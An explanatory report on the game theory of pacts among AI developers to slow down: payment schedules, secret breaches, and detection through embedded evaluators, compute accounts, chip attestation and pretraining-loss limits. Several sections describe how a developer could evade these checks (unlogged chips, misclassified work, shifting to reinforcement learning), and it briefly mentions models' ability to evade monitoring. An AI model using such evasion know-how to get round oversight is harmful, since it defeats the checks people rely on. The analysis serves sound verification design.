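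Suppose A and B regard every imputation as acceptable. At signing, A's total can be anything from 12 to 20. On the original schedule, A has received 2 by the start of period 2, and an imputation of the remaining 22 gives it another 12 to 16, for a total of 14 to 18. By period 3 it has received 7 and can get 8 to 10 more, for a total of 15 to 17. Both ranges lie within the original one. Without transfers, A would have had 5 after the first period and might have bargained its way to a total of 21, above the original maximum of 20. The bond therefore also limits what A can extract from B if they renegotiate.

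If the rule picks out a single division, as an equal split does, the parties have nothing to switch to, and strong time consistency is the same as the ordinary kind. The two differ when the rule allows a choice. Petrosyan gives the example of a single decision-maker who wants to finish as close as possible to each of three points. If the points are too far away to reach in the time available, a straight course toward any place between them is efficient, meaning that no other course ends closer to all three. Each such course remains efficient all the way, so the set of them is time-consistent. But the set is not strongly time-consistent, because someone who follows one course for half the time and then changes to another could have ended closer to all three points by going straight.

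A group can also get strong time consistency by narrowing the set of divisions it accepts. Petrosyan and Pankratova (2017), in *Construction of strongly time-consistent subcores in differential games with prescribed duration*, take the largest fraction of the remaining joint payoff that a coalition can secure at any date on the cooperative path. They then guarantee the coalition that fraction of the total joint payoff from the start. They prove that the set of divisions meeting these guarantees lies inside the ordinary core and is strongly time-consistent.

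Under the hostile characteristic function, A could secure 11 of 30, 10 of 22 and 5 of 12 at the three dates, and B could secure 9, 5 and 1. A's largest fraction is 10/22, or about 45 percent, and B's is 9/30, or 30 percent. A must then get between about 13.6 and 21 of the 30 at signing, whereas the ordinary core allows anything from 11 to 21. Applying the same method to the racing values gives A a minimum of two thirds (8 of 12 at period 3) and B a minimum of one third (10 of 30 at signing). These minimums add up to one, so the only possible division is 20 for A and 10 for B. This rules out the equal split of the gains, 16 for A and 14 for B, and B gains nothing from the pact because it could get 10 by racing. Full protection against a change of rule can therefore leave little room for bargaining.

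### If the pact breaks down anyway

A party might leave even though it loses by doing so, out of anger or misjudgment, or because it threatened to leave and now feels bound to follow through. *Technical Note* (Yeung, 2006) considers players who use "irrational" acts to extort additional gains, and proposes a condition under which a player would still be better off for having cooperated, even if such behavior appeared later. The condition is that, at every date, what a party has received so far plus its current racing value must be at least its racing value at the start, with all amounts valued at the same date.

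Without transfers, B fails this test at period 2 because 3 + 6 = 9 is less than 10. With the schedule, B has received 6 by then, so it passes with 6 + 6 = 12. A also passes at period 2, since 2 + 12 = 14 is more than 12. Both pass again at period 3, when A has 7 + 8 = 15 and B has 11 + 2 = 13.

*The D.W.K. Yeung Condition for Cooperative Differential Games with Nontransferable Payoffs* (Belitskaia) gives a sufficient condition that is easier to check. In discrete form, a party's payment in each period must be at least as large as the drop in its racing value during that period. B's racing value falls by 4 in period 1, so earning 3 does not meet the condition, but receiving 6 does.

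With an equal split and no discounting, Yeung's condition holds exactly when the surplus from the pact never exceeds its size at signing. It holds in the main example, where the surplus shrinks from 8 to 4 to 2. But suppose the first period is a pause during which an outside developer catches up, and the racing values at period 2 fall to 8 for A and 4 for B. The pact can still earn them 22, so the surplus has grown to 10. The schedule pays A 3 and B 5 in the first period. If the pact then collapses, A finishes with 3 + 8 = 11 and B with 5 + 4 = 9, whereas racing from the start would have brought them 12 and 10. No transfer between them can make up both losses, because their combined total is 20 instead of 22.

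This pact is time-consistent by a wide margin because both developers would now lose so much by leaving. Those potential losses also make it dangerous to sign with a partner that might behave erratically or threaten to let the pact collapse to demand more. Pauses are especially likely to create this situation, since developers make most of the sacrifices early and see the benefit later.

Belitskaia's paper deals with players who cannot transfer payoffs to one another, so each player's own total is spread over time. At each moment the player receives the racing value it is losing plus a nonnegative part of its gain from cooperating. Any schedule of this form meets Yeung's condition. In the main example, A would save 3 of its period 1 earnings until period 3, and B would borrow 3 in period 1 and repay it in period 3. But the saving would help keep A in the pact only if A lost the money by leaving,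 so even developers that never paid each other would need somebody to hold the deposit.

### Sharing the cost of cutting pollution

The best-known full application, in Petrosjan and Zaccour's (2003) *Time-consistent Shapley value allocation of pollution cost reduction*, is about countries that share a polluted environment (Petrosjan is another spelling of Petrosyan). *Adaptation and the Allocation of Pollution Reduction Costs* (Benchekroun and Taherkhani, 2013) sets out a version of the model in full. Each country's emissions add to a common stock of pollution, which decays at a constant rate. Each country bears the cost of cutting its emissions, which rises with the square of the cut, and damage proportional to the stock. The game has no final date, and all countries discount at the same rate.

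A country acting alone cuts its emissions only as far as its own damage justifies. Under cooperation, each country counts the damage to all of them and cuts further. The countries divide the total cost by the Shapley value, which they recalculate at every date for the pollution level on the cooperative path. The continuous-time formula then converts each country's share into payments due over time.

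A two-country example with invented figures shows the result. Suppose a unit of pollution does damage of 3 a year in country 1 and 1 a year in country 2, and cutting emissions by x units costs x²/2 a year. The discount rate is 0.1 and the decay rate is 0.4. Acting alone, country 1 would cut its emissions by 6 and country 2 by 2. Together they cut by 8 each, at a cost of 32 a year each. Under the IDP, each country bears its own damage, but country 1 pays 56 of the combined 64 for the cuts and country 2 pays 8. Country 1 therefore sends country 2 24 every year, whatever the pollution level. This payment keeps country 2 willing to make cuts that mostly benefit country 1.

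*Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players* extends this kind of model to three players and to seasons in which the environment absorbs pollution at different rates. In its model, each player receives the production profit it would have made without cooperation, pays for the damage from the actual pollution stock, and bears a fixed fraction of the profit that the group gives up by producing less. So the payments can follow a simple rule even if the model is complicated.

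*The Detalization of the Irrational Behavior Proof Condition* (Yeung, Petrosyan and colleagues, 2010) also uses the pollution game, to demonstrate an extension of Yeung's condition from single players to coalitions.

Benchekroun and Taherkhani found that if one country becomes less vulnerable to pollution, for example by building levees, dividing costs by the Shapley value raises the bills of all the others, even though the total cost falls. Suppose country 1's damage drops from 3 to 2 a year. The best joint plan is then for each country to cut by 6 instead of 8, and country 1's annual payment to country 2 falls from 24 to 9. After receiving it, country 2 pays 9 toward the cuts instead of 8, and also lives with more pollution. Similarly, a developer that shielded its business from a rival's accident would have less reason to pay that rival for restraint.

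Researchers have proposed using an IDP in pollution agreements. *Cost allocation for the problem of pollution reduction* (Luqman, Peng and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which grants credits for projects that reduce emissions, could divide costs by the Shapley value and schedule the payments with an IDP. Nobody appears to have documented a real agreement, on pollution or anything else, that paid its members on such a schedule.

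## What a secret breach gains, and how it is found

The payment schedule keeps A and B in the pact as long as each would notice at once if the other left. At the start of period 2, A can expect 14 from staying and 12 from openly returning to racing. But A could also pretend to stay, submitting models for B's tests while secretly training a stronger one. Suppose this earns A 9 in period 2 instead of 5, because B is still holding back, and B finds out only when the period is over. Both then race in period 3, which earns A another 8. A ends up with 17, which is 3 more than it would get by complying.

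| A's conduct from period 2 on | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the pact | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Races openly, or breaches and B finds out at once | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Breaches, and B finds out at the end of period 2 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Breaches, and B never finds out | 9 | 13 | 22 |

(The 13 consists of 10 that A earns by breaching again and the 3 that an unsuspecting B still pays it.)

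Time consistency covers only open racing, so it does not rule out a secret breach. The payments reduce the temptation, though. Without them, A would earn only 11 from that point on by complying, and a secret breach would gain it 6 instead of 3. B faces the same temptation. If a secret breach raised B's period 2 earnings from 5 to 9, B would get 9 + 2 = 11 from that point on, compared with 8 for complying.

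A will comply if B is likely enough to catch a breach early. If B discovers the breach at once with probability p, A can expect 12p + 17(1 − p), which is no more than the 14 it gets by complying once p reaches 0.6. Alternatively, A could put up a deposit that it forfeits whenever B catches it, even late. Any deposit above 3 makes the breach worse for A than complying. The two remedies can also be combined, so that with a deposit of 1, a 40 percent chance of immediate discovery is enough. The deposit comes on top of the 3 that A hands over in period 1, and A has received only 2 by the start of period 2, so it would have to find some of the money elsewhere.

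The 60 percent is probably too low, because the hidden model should also help A in the race that follows. If the model raised A's period 3 earnings from 8 to 10, the chance of immediate discovery would have to be 71 percent.

If A forfeits its deposit of 3, B should get no more than 2 of it, and somebody other than B has to decide whether A broke the rules. At period 2, B would get 8 by staying in the pact. If it could end the pact by falsely accusing A and collect the whole deposit, it would get 6 + 3 = 9.

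### Stability against individual deviations

Parilina and Zaccour turn the requirement that no secret breach should pay into a formal condition, which they call stability against individual deviations. For each party i and each period t, it reads

β_i(t) + δ β_i(t+1) + … ≥ h_i(t) + δ R_i(t+1)

The left side is everything the party has yet to receive under the payment scheme. On the right, h_i(t) is what it earns in period t by breaching while the others comply, and R_i(t+1) is its racing value one period later, starting from the position the breach created. The inequality must hold for the most profitable breach available.

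Suppose that in every period, either developer would earn 4 more by secretly breaching the pact than by keeping it, and that the breach leaves the later racing values unchanged.

| Start of period | To come for A and B on the schedule | From a secret breach | From open racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 and 14 | 21 and 13 | 12 and 10 |
| 2 | 14 and 8 | 17 and 11 | 12 and 6 |
| 3 | 9 and 3 | 10 and 10 | 8 and 2 |

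The schedule beats open racing in every case, but it beats a secret breach only for B in period 1. No other way of sharing the pact's earnings would solve this, because at signing A would need 21 and B 13, a total of 34, and the pact earns only 30.

If inspections at signing made a breach in period 1 impossible, the developers could sustain their agreement with a common fund. In period 1, A receives nothing, B receives 2, and the other 6 go into the fund. In period 2, A receives 7 and B receives 1, and the fund grows to 8. In period 3, each receives 10, which empties the fund. If a developer that breaches loses its claim on the fund, neither can gain at any date by breaching, secretly or openly. But the split is no longer equal, since A receives 17 in total and B receives 13, and the developers can't use three quarters of their first-period earnings until later.

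When no such scheme exists, Parilina and Zaccour suggest dropping one of the requirements or working out how patient the players would have to be. More patience would not help A and B, because they already value later money as highly as money today. If breaches were possible from the first day, A and B would have to deposit at least 4 of their own money before starting.

### Will B really punish A?

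This seems to conflict with Petrosyan's proof that payments on an IDP schedule can support cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on punishment strategies, in which everyone cooperates until one player deviates and the others then punish that player. But it assumes the others can respond almost immediately, whereas Parilina and Zaccour let the deviator benefit for a whole period first, which seems closer to a secret training run.

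Petrosyan's punishment is also harsher than a race. If B did nothing in period 3 except try to harm A, A could secure only 5 instead of 8. Breaching would then bring A 9 + 5 = 14, the same as complying, so the threat would be just enough to deter A if A believed it. But carrying out the threat would hurt B's own business, and a Nash equilibrium does not require that B would want to carry it out. The threat of a race is more believable, since racing is B's best response to a rival that races.

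Even the ordinary race may not follow a breach. Parilina and Zaccour assume that after a breach, everyone plays noncooperatively for the rest of the game, and they consider this natural. But when B discovers the breach at the start of period 3, it can race and get 2, or overlook the breach, keep to the schedule and get 3. If B forgives, A collects 9 in period 3 as planned and has 18 in total, even more than the 17 it would get if B retaliated.

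B could demand better terms for continuing. The pact still yields 12 in period 3 and a race only 10, so B can demand at most the surplus of 2. If B gets all of it, A receives 8 for the period and 17 overall, still well above 14.

Forgiveness also undermines early detection. If B catches A at the very start of period 2 and they carry on as agreed, A gets its 14 and has lost nothing by trying. The breach is then worth attempting at any chance of success, however small, and the 60 percent figure no longer applies. A deposit avoids this problem as long as an outside agent holds it and has no discretion to give it back. To outweigh the 18, it would have to be more than 4. (B might have its own reasons not to forgive, such as its reputation with other developers, but A can only guess at those.)

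### The last period

By period 3, neither developer has any future cooperation to lose, and B still owes A 3. If A expects B to keep that money, it expects only 5 + 6 = 11 from staying in the pact from period 2 onward. Racing would bring 12, so A leaves a period early. The problem at the end of the pact has moved back to the middle, and in a longer pact it could start even earlier. Parilina and Zaccour cite experiments in which players gave up some early gains to keep cooperation going, but typically stopped near the end.

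Placing the 3 with an escrow agent in period 1 prevents this. It also removes B's gain from a secret breach, since B then stands to gain 11 at period 2 whether it complies or cheats.

The agent should not pay out until inspectors have gone through the records, because a breach in period 3 will be discovered only after the period ends, if at all. The deposits would also have to be larger. Since a breach in period 3 earns 10 instead of 6, B would need to deposit at least 4, and A would need to add at least 1 to the 3 already deposited.

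A pact is easier to sustain when its end date is further away. With the first set of figures in Parilina and Zaccour's repeated prisoner's dilemma, savings can sustain a two-period pact only if the discount factor is at least 0.83. A three-period pact needs only 0.54, and the minimum falls toward about 0.45 as the game gets longer. A pause that lasts until researchers reach some safety milestone has no fixed last period, but its members will probably see the milestone coming and may start to prepare for the race before researchers reach it.

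### Evaluators inside the company

All of this depends on how soon B would learn of a breach. If a period is a year and A's gain from cheating builds up evenly, the breach is worthwhile for A unless B finds out within about 21 weeks, or 40 percent of the year. This assumes that B then actually races.

The most direct way to find a secret breach is to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can watch models during training,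 follow the decisions about building and releasing them, talk to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

A frontier training run requires many chips and people, so an evaluator with extensive access to a developer's systems might notice a forbidden run within days. To hide it, the developer would have to keep the work off the systems evaluators can see, for example by using another company's data center, and keep the people involved from talking. That is possible, but difficult for a project large enough to be worth the risk.

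Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR's staff are too few and too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But it takes no payment for its evaluations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although the companies give it access and free use of their models. The objection about revocable access seems weaker for a pact than for a voluntary arrangement. If the pact treated the loss of access as a breach, A could not remove the evaluators without B learning that something was wrong. The objections about staff numbers and independence would remain.

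OpenAI has so far allowed less. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR and three other organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. METR's first alignment assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, so it would do little to detect a second run that OpenAI had not mentioned. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A refusal would be an ambiguous warning sign to a rival judging compliance, because a developer that was keeping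 the pact might refuse in order to protect its secrets.

### What a rival would learn from METR's assessment

METR's first deep investigation gives some idea of how this would work in practice, although it was meant to measure the speed of Anthropic's progress and there was no pact to enforce. METR analyzed internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. Its main finding, as Chan and Huamani report, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

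Eleven weeks is well under the 21 that A and B can tolerate, if the inspectors start looking when the breach starts. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove secrets that might help other AI developers move faster. Under a pact, those same developers would be waiting for the results.

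A few weeks earlier, METR staff had published a much lighter review, based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. METR learned more from its deeper access in the later review, but could publish less of what it learned. It secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

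In a pact, the evaluators might only need to send B a verdict and could keep the evidence to themselves. This already works in practice, since METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions freely. But B would have to trust METR's judgment, and judging is hard in the cases that matter. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it as a whole.

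Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If A and B had a pact with a limit of 2, B would have to decide whether to end it over a figure of 1.97.

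### Accounts of computing power

A training run is easier to define than a rate of progress, and it requires chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers slow down by using less of their computing power (compute) to make models more capable, and that they publish accounts of their compute use to prove it. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and serving customers rises to 51 percent.

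Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it ran on and for how long, which code and data it used, and, for jobs that answer queries, whether the output feeds into training. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, counting anything that helps capabilities as capabilities work even if it also helps safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with short descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it had counted as other work. An outside auditor would check the accounts. Reports every two weeks could reveal a large unexplained shift long before the 21 weeks were up.

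Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating. Two of the evasions that worry them most are using chips the log does not cover and classifying capabilities work as something else. Either can happen without an outright lie, as employees learn to describe their projects to suit the target. Executives might also lie, or a group of employees might deceive them. To deter misreporting, Dean and Larsen want the accounts to go into documents with legal consequences, such as financial disclosures. They estimate that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

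That is an estimate for a design, and no auditor has tested it on a company that was trying to cheat. If it means 6 percent of a company's whole compute, a developer with an allowance of 20 percent could be using 26, almost a third more than it agreed to, but still a much smaller breach than going back to 66. If A's extra earnings of 4 came from the full increase of 46 percentage points, and smaller increases raised earnings in proportion, then hiding 6 points would earn A about 0.5, though the first few points might well be worth more than the later ones. The most that developers can achieve may be an ε-equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Parilina and Zaccour mention it as an alternative where full stability is unattainable.

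Some of the reporting might also come from the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe AI chips with an extra processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, which would reduce the dependence on a company's own logs. They write mainly about agreements under which countries would detect violations and then retaliate.

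Somebody could tamper with the chips, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart about one in every thousand. An attacker who put 1,000 altered chips into production would then have a 63 percent chance of being caught at that stage, slightly more than the 60 percent that A and B need. Stealing a finished model might take only one altered chip, which the sampling would almost certainly miss. The scheme would also need factories, inspectors and an international body that everyone trusts, so it would do little for two companies that want a pact next year.

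### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring the models themselves. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss (or perplexity, a related number) measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower loss is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

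Pachocki supported this with OpenAI's own figures. He acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic followed with its own loss curve in December. Both companies have therefore given up some secrecy that a pact would require them to give up.

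Inspectors would also have little time to find a breach. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that, across the 13 models in OpenAI's series, the measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, a developer makes the old yearly gain in about seven weeks, so one that ignored the limit for 21 weeks could get ahead by about three years of progress at the old rate.

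A loss limit restricts what developers may build, but B would still need evaluators or compute accounts to detect a model that a developer has not reported. Reported numbers can also mislead. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity and so pass any limit. An auditor would spot that at once, but might have trouble judging a company that changed its training objective or data for plausibly innocent reasons. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and try to elicit concealed abilities. They also point out that Pachocki does not name anyone to settle disputes.

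Companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared test set.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. As oaoage summarizes them, loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, companies can change the measured loss by altering the training setup or the test format, and a limit would push development toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Several models illustrate the first drawback. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130,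 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 yet scored only 137.

A could gain most of the advantage of racing without breaking any rule by moving its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Better detection would not help the pact, because there would be no breach to find. Lorica (2026) relays the same concern in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, but they still favor the limit as a first standard that developers could extend later.

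Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would be harder to get around, but it is also harder to measure precisely. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and could only estimate that Anthropic's pace had increased by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.

### The size of the head start

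Better detection can reduce what A gains from a breach. So can designing the pact so that a developer that breaks it has less to work with. Larsen and colleagues warn about "overhang", meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Under a loss limit, researchers can keep discovering better training methods that they are not yet allowed to apply at full scale. A company that breaks the limit can apply them all at once, and may come close to the capabilities it would have had without the limit.

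Almost every way of slowing down leaves some overhang, a reserve that a developer can use to speed up again. If developers move compute from research to serving customers, a defector can move it back. If they agree to wait before using a finished model, a defector already has the model. Waiting probably gives the largest head start, because the defector can use the model immediately, whereas one that moves compute back to research must still run experiments and train a model. All members of the pact would have a similar reserve, so an open breakdown need not favor any of them. The advantage goes to the developer that starts using its reserve while the others still think the pact is in force.

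Suppose a different design reduced A's earnings from a secret breach in period 2 of the example from 9 to 7. A would then finish with 15 instead of 17, and the chance of immediate discovery needed to deter it would fall from 60 percent to one in three. For this reason, Larsen and colleagues would add restrictions on research into better pretraining methods. A defector would then have less research to draw on, but breaches would be harder to detect, because a few researchers running small experiments are much less noticeable than a frontier training run.

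## Models and experiments in which developers race or slow down

The payoffs of A and B are invented, so they don't show how strong the temptation to race would really be. In two models by Fudenberg and Koh, that temptation follows from a few basic quantities, such as how fast profits grow with capability and how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. The firms in these models never pay one another, so any pact that holds there does not need an IDP.

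### Pacing along a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time; at or below it, no disaster can occur. The hazard, or the rate at which such a disaster arrives, stays the same or rises as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. If the firms pause after crossing the threshold, the danger remains until safety research catches up with the dangerous model that already exists.

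A firm's profit rises at the proportional rate α with each unit of its own capability and falls at the rate β with each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at the rate r and care about a disaster only because it would end those profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that a firm would be easier to keep from racing if it also cared about the harm to others.

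Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace, both develop at speed g and take no risk. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so the future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of current profit. If they race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard λ acts as extra discounting, so the future is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). When the hazard varies with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give the race the same value.

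In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is 1/2 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5 = 0.400 and racing 1/2.9 = 0.345. Whether the firms will actually pace depends on two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, permanent pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both are equilibria |
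| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, racing is not |

In these equilibria, each firm bases its speed only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and neither could do better from any position.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. If the hazard is smaller than that, racing is better than slowing down even for the two firms jointly. The upper cutoff is the growth that a firm gives up when it slows down alone, which is higher because its rival is still racing.

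Between the cutoffs, the firms have a coordination problem, like A and B in the one-period game with a 30 percent chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the payoffs of a leader that is on the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research until the rival draws level and then races, it gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396. If it races at once, its payoff is 0.3448.

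Above the upper cutoff, the leader prefers to hold back even though the rival never will. Only a leader can reduce the risk by slowing down, because if the firms are level and one slows, the other's model immediately becomes the most advanced.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, the leader decides whether to wait, and the two can pace again once they are level. Because this does not rely on lasting punishment, the problem of forgiveness is less serious than it was for A and B. A breach that the rival sees at once brings a temporary lead and a period of danger, which is not worth it for a firm that prefers pacing to racing.

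But if the firms are already too far above the threshold when they draw level, they race on, because pausing would leave them in danger and without growth for too long. With the example's figures, the model's formulas imply that they would pause for at most 0.12 time units at a constant hazard of 0.9, and at most 0.04 at a hazard of 0.6. So the firms can sustain a pact much more easily if they sign it before capabilities have moved far ahead of safety research.

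In the model, faster safety research helps because developers give up less by holding back. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster research also makes a race less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

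### Time consistency without payments

Fudenberg and Koh also have a result that covers a much wider range of profit functions. They assume only that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a proportional rate of at least α, that its rival's progress never raises its profit, that the values of pacing and racing are finite, and that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. This limit on the hazard makes the threat of a race credible, because it ensures that a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race.

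Under these assumptions, two firms that start at the threshold with equal capabilities can pace forever if and only if, at every capability level they will later reach, pacing from then on is worth at least as much to each firm as racing from then on. That is, permanent pacing is then the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither firm could gain by changing its strategy at any point, whatever has happened before. This equilibrium is supported by a trigger strategy, in which each firm paces until either one stops pacing, then races forever.

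This is dynamic individual rationality, the weaker of the two time-consistency conditions. Since there are no payments, each firm has to meet it from its own earnings.

In principle, the firms would have to check this at infinitely many capability levels, but with the exponential profits of the basic model, one check is enough. Both values are proportional to current profit, so they rise by the same factor as capability grows, and their ratio stays at 0.400 to 0.345. A pact that is worth signing therefore remains worth keeping. This result depends on the profit function, and real developers could not count on it.

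Suppose, for example, that customers start to pay much more for improvements once models pass some level, so that α rises from 2 to 3 for both firms. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing from that level on is worth 1/2 = 0.500, while racing is worth 1/1.9 = 0.526. The firms therefore cannot sustain permanent pacing, even if that level is so far away that pacing is worth more than racing when valued today. Payments between the firms would not help, because both would rather race once they reach that level.

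Payments might help if only one of the firms wanted to race. Suppose firm 1 has an α of 3, firm 2 has an α of 2, and both now earn a profit of 1 per unit of time. Firm 1 would gain 0.026 by racing and firm 2 would lose 0.055, so firm 2 could afford to pay firm 1 to keep the pact. But firm 1's profit grows faster along the pacing path, and so does the compensation it needs. After about 1.5 time units, that compensation exceeds everything firm 2 gains from the pact. From then on, the two would earn more in total by racing, so no payment schedule could keep them both in the pact.

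The most profitable pact may also not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms so patient that the discounted profit of one that races alone keeps growing, even after allowing for the risk of disaster. The firms in the numerical example are too impatient for this. If the hazard is constant and lies between the two cutoffs, such firms can both earn more by taking turns, one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. Each firm has a reason to keep cooperating in this way, but doing so exposes both to a danger that pacing avoids entirely. The theory behind the IDP starts from the path with the largest joint payoff, and for such firms that path would not be pacing. A public that wants safety would therefore need to know the terms of the developers' agreement.

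### How late discovery can come

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm keeps each new model internal for a fixed time L. The model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly starts to race can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival reacts, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows.

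If the hazard is constant, their formula for the value of such a breach simplifies to

B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL) (1/a − 1/b)

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The value of an open race is 1/b, and the value of racing beside a rival that never notices is 1/a. As the lag grows, the value of a breach rises from the first figure toward the second. Pacing can last as long as B(L) is no larger than the value of pacing.

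The lags in the table were calculated for this report from Fudenberg and Koh's formula, using the values of α, β, r and g from their example and a constant hazard. They give no numerical lags.

| Hazard | Open race | Rival never notices | Pacing | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
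| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.400 | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.9, for instance, a is 2.4 and b is 2.9. Setting B(L) = 0.400 gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so the lag L is about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, the same steps give e^(−2.1L) = 0.832, so L is about 0.09.

The time units do not correspond to months or years, because nobody has fitted the model to AI companies, but the lags can be compared by the head start they give a defector. With a lag of 0.61, the models that a defector has built by the time of discovery would eventually raise its profit by 84 percent compared with pacing, whereas a lag of 0.09 would reduce that gain to 9 percent. At the lower hazard, the pact breaks down unless the rival catches the defector almost immediately.

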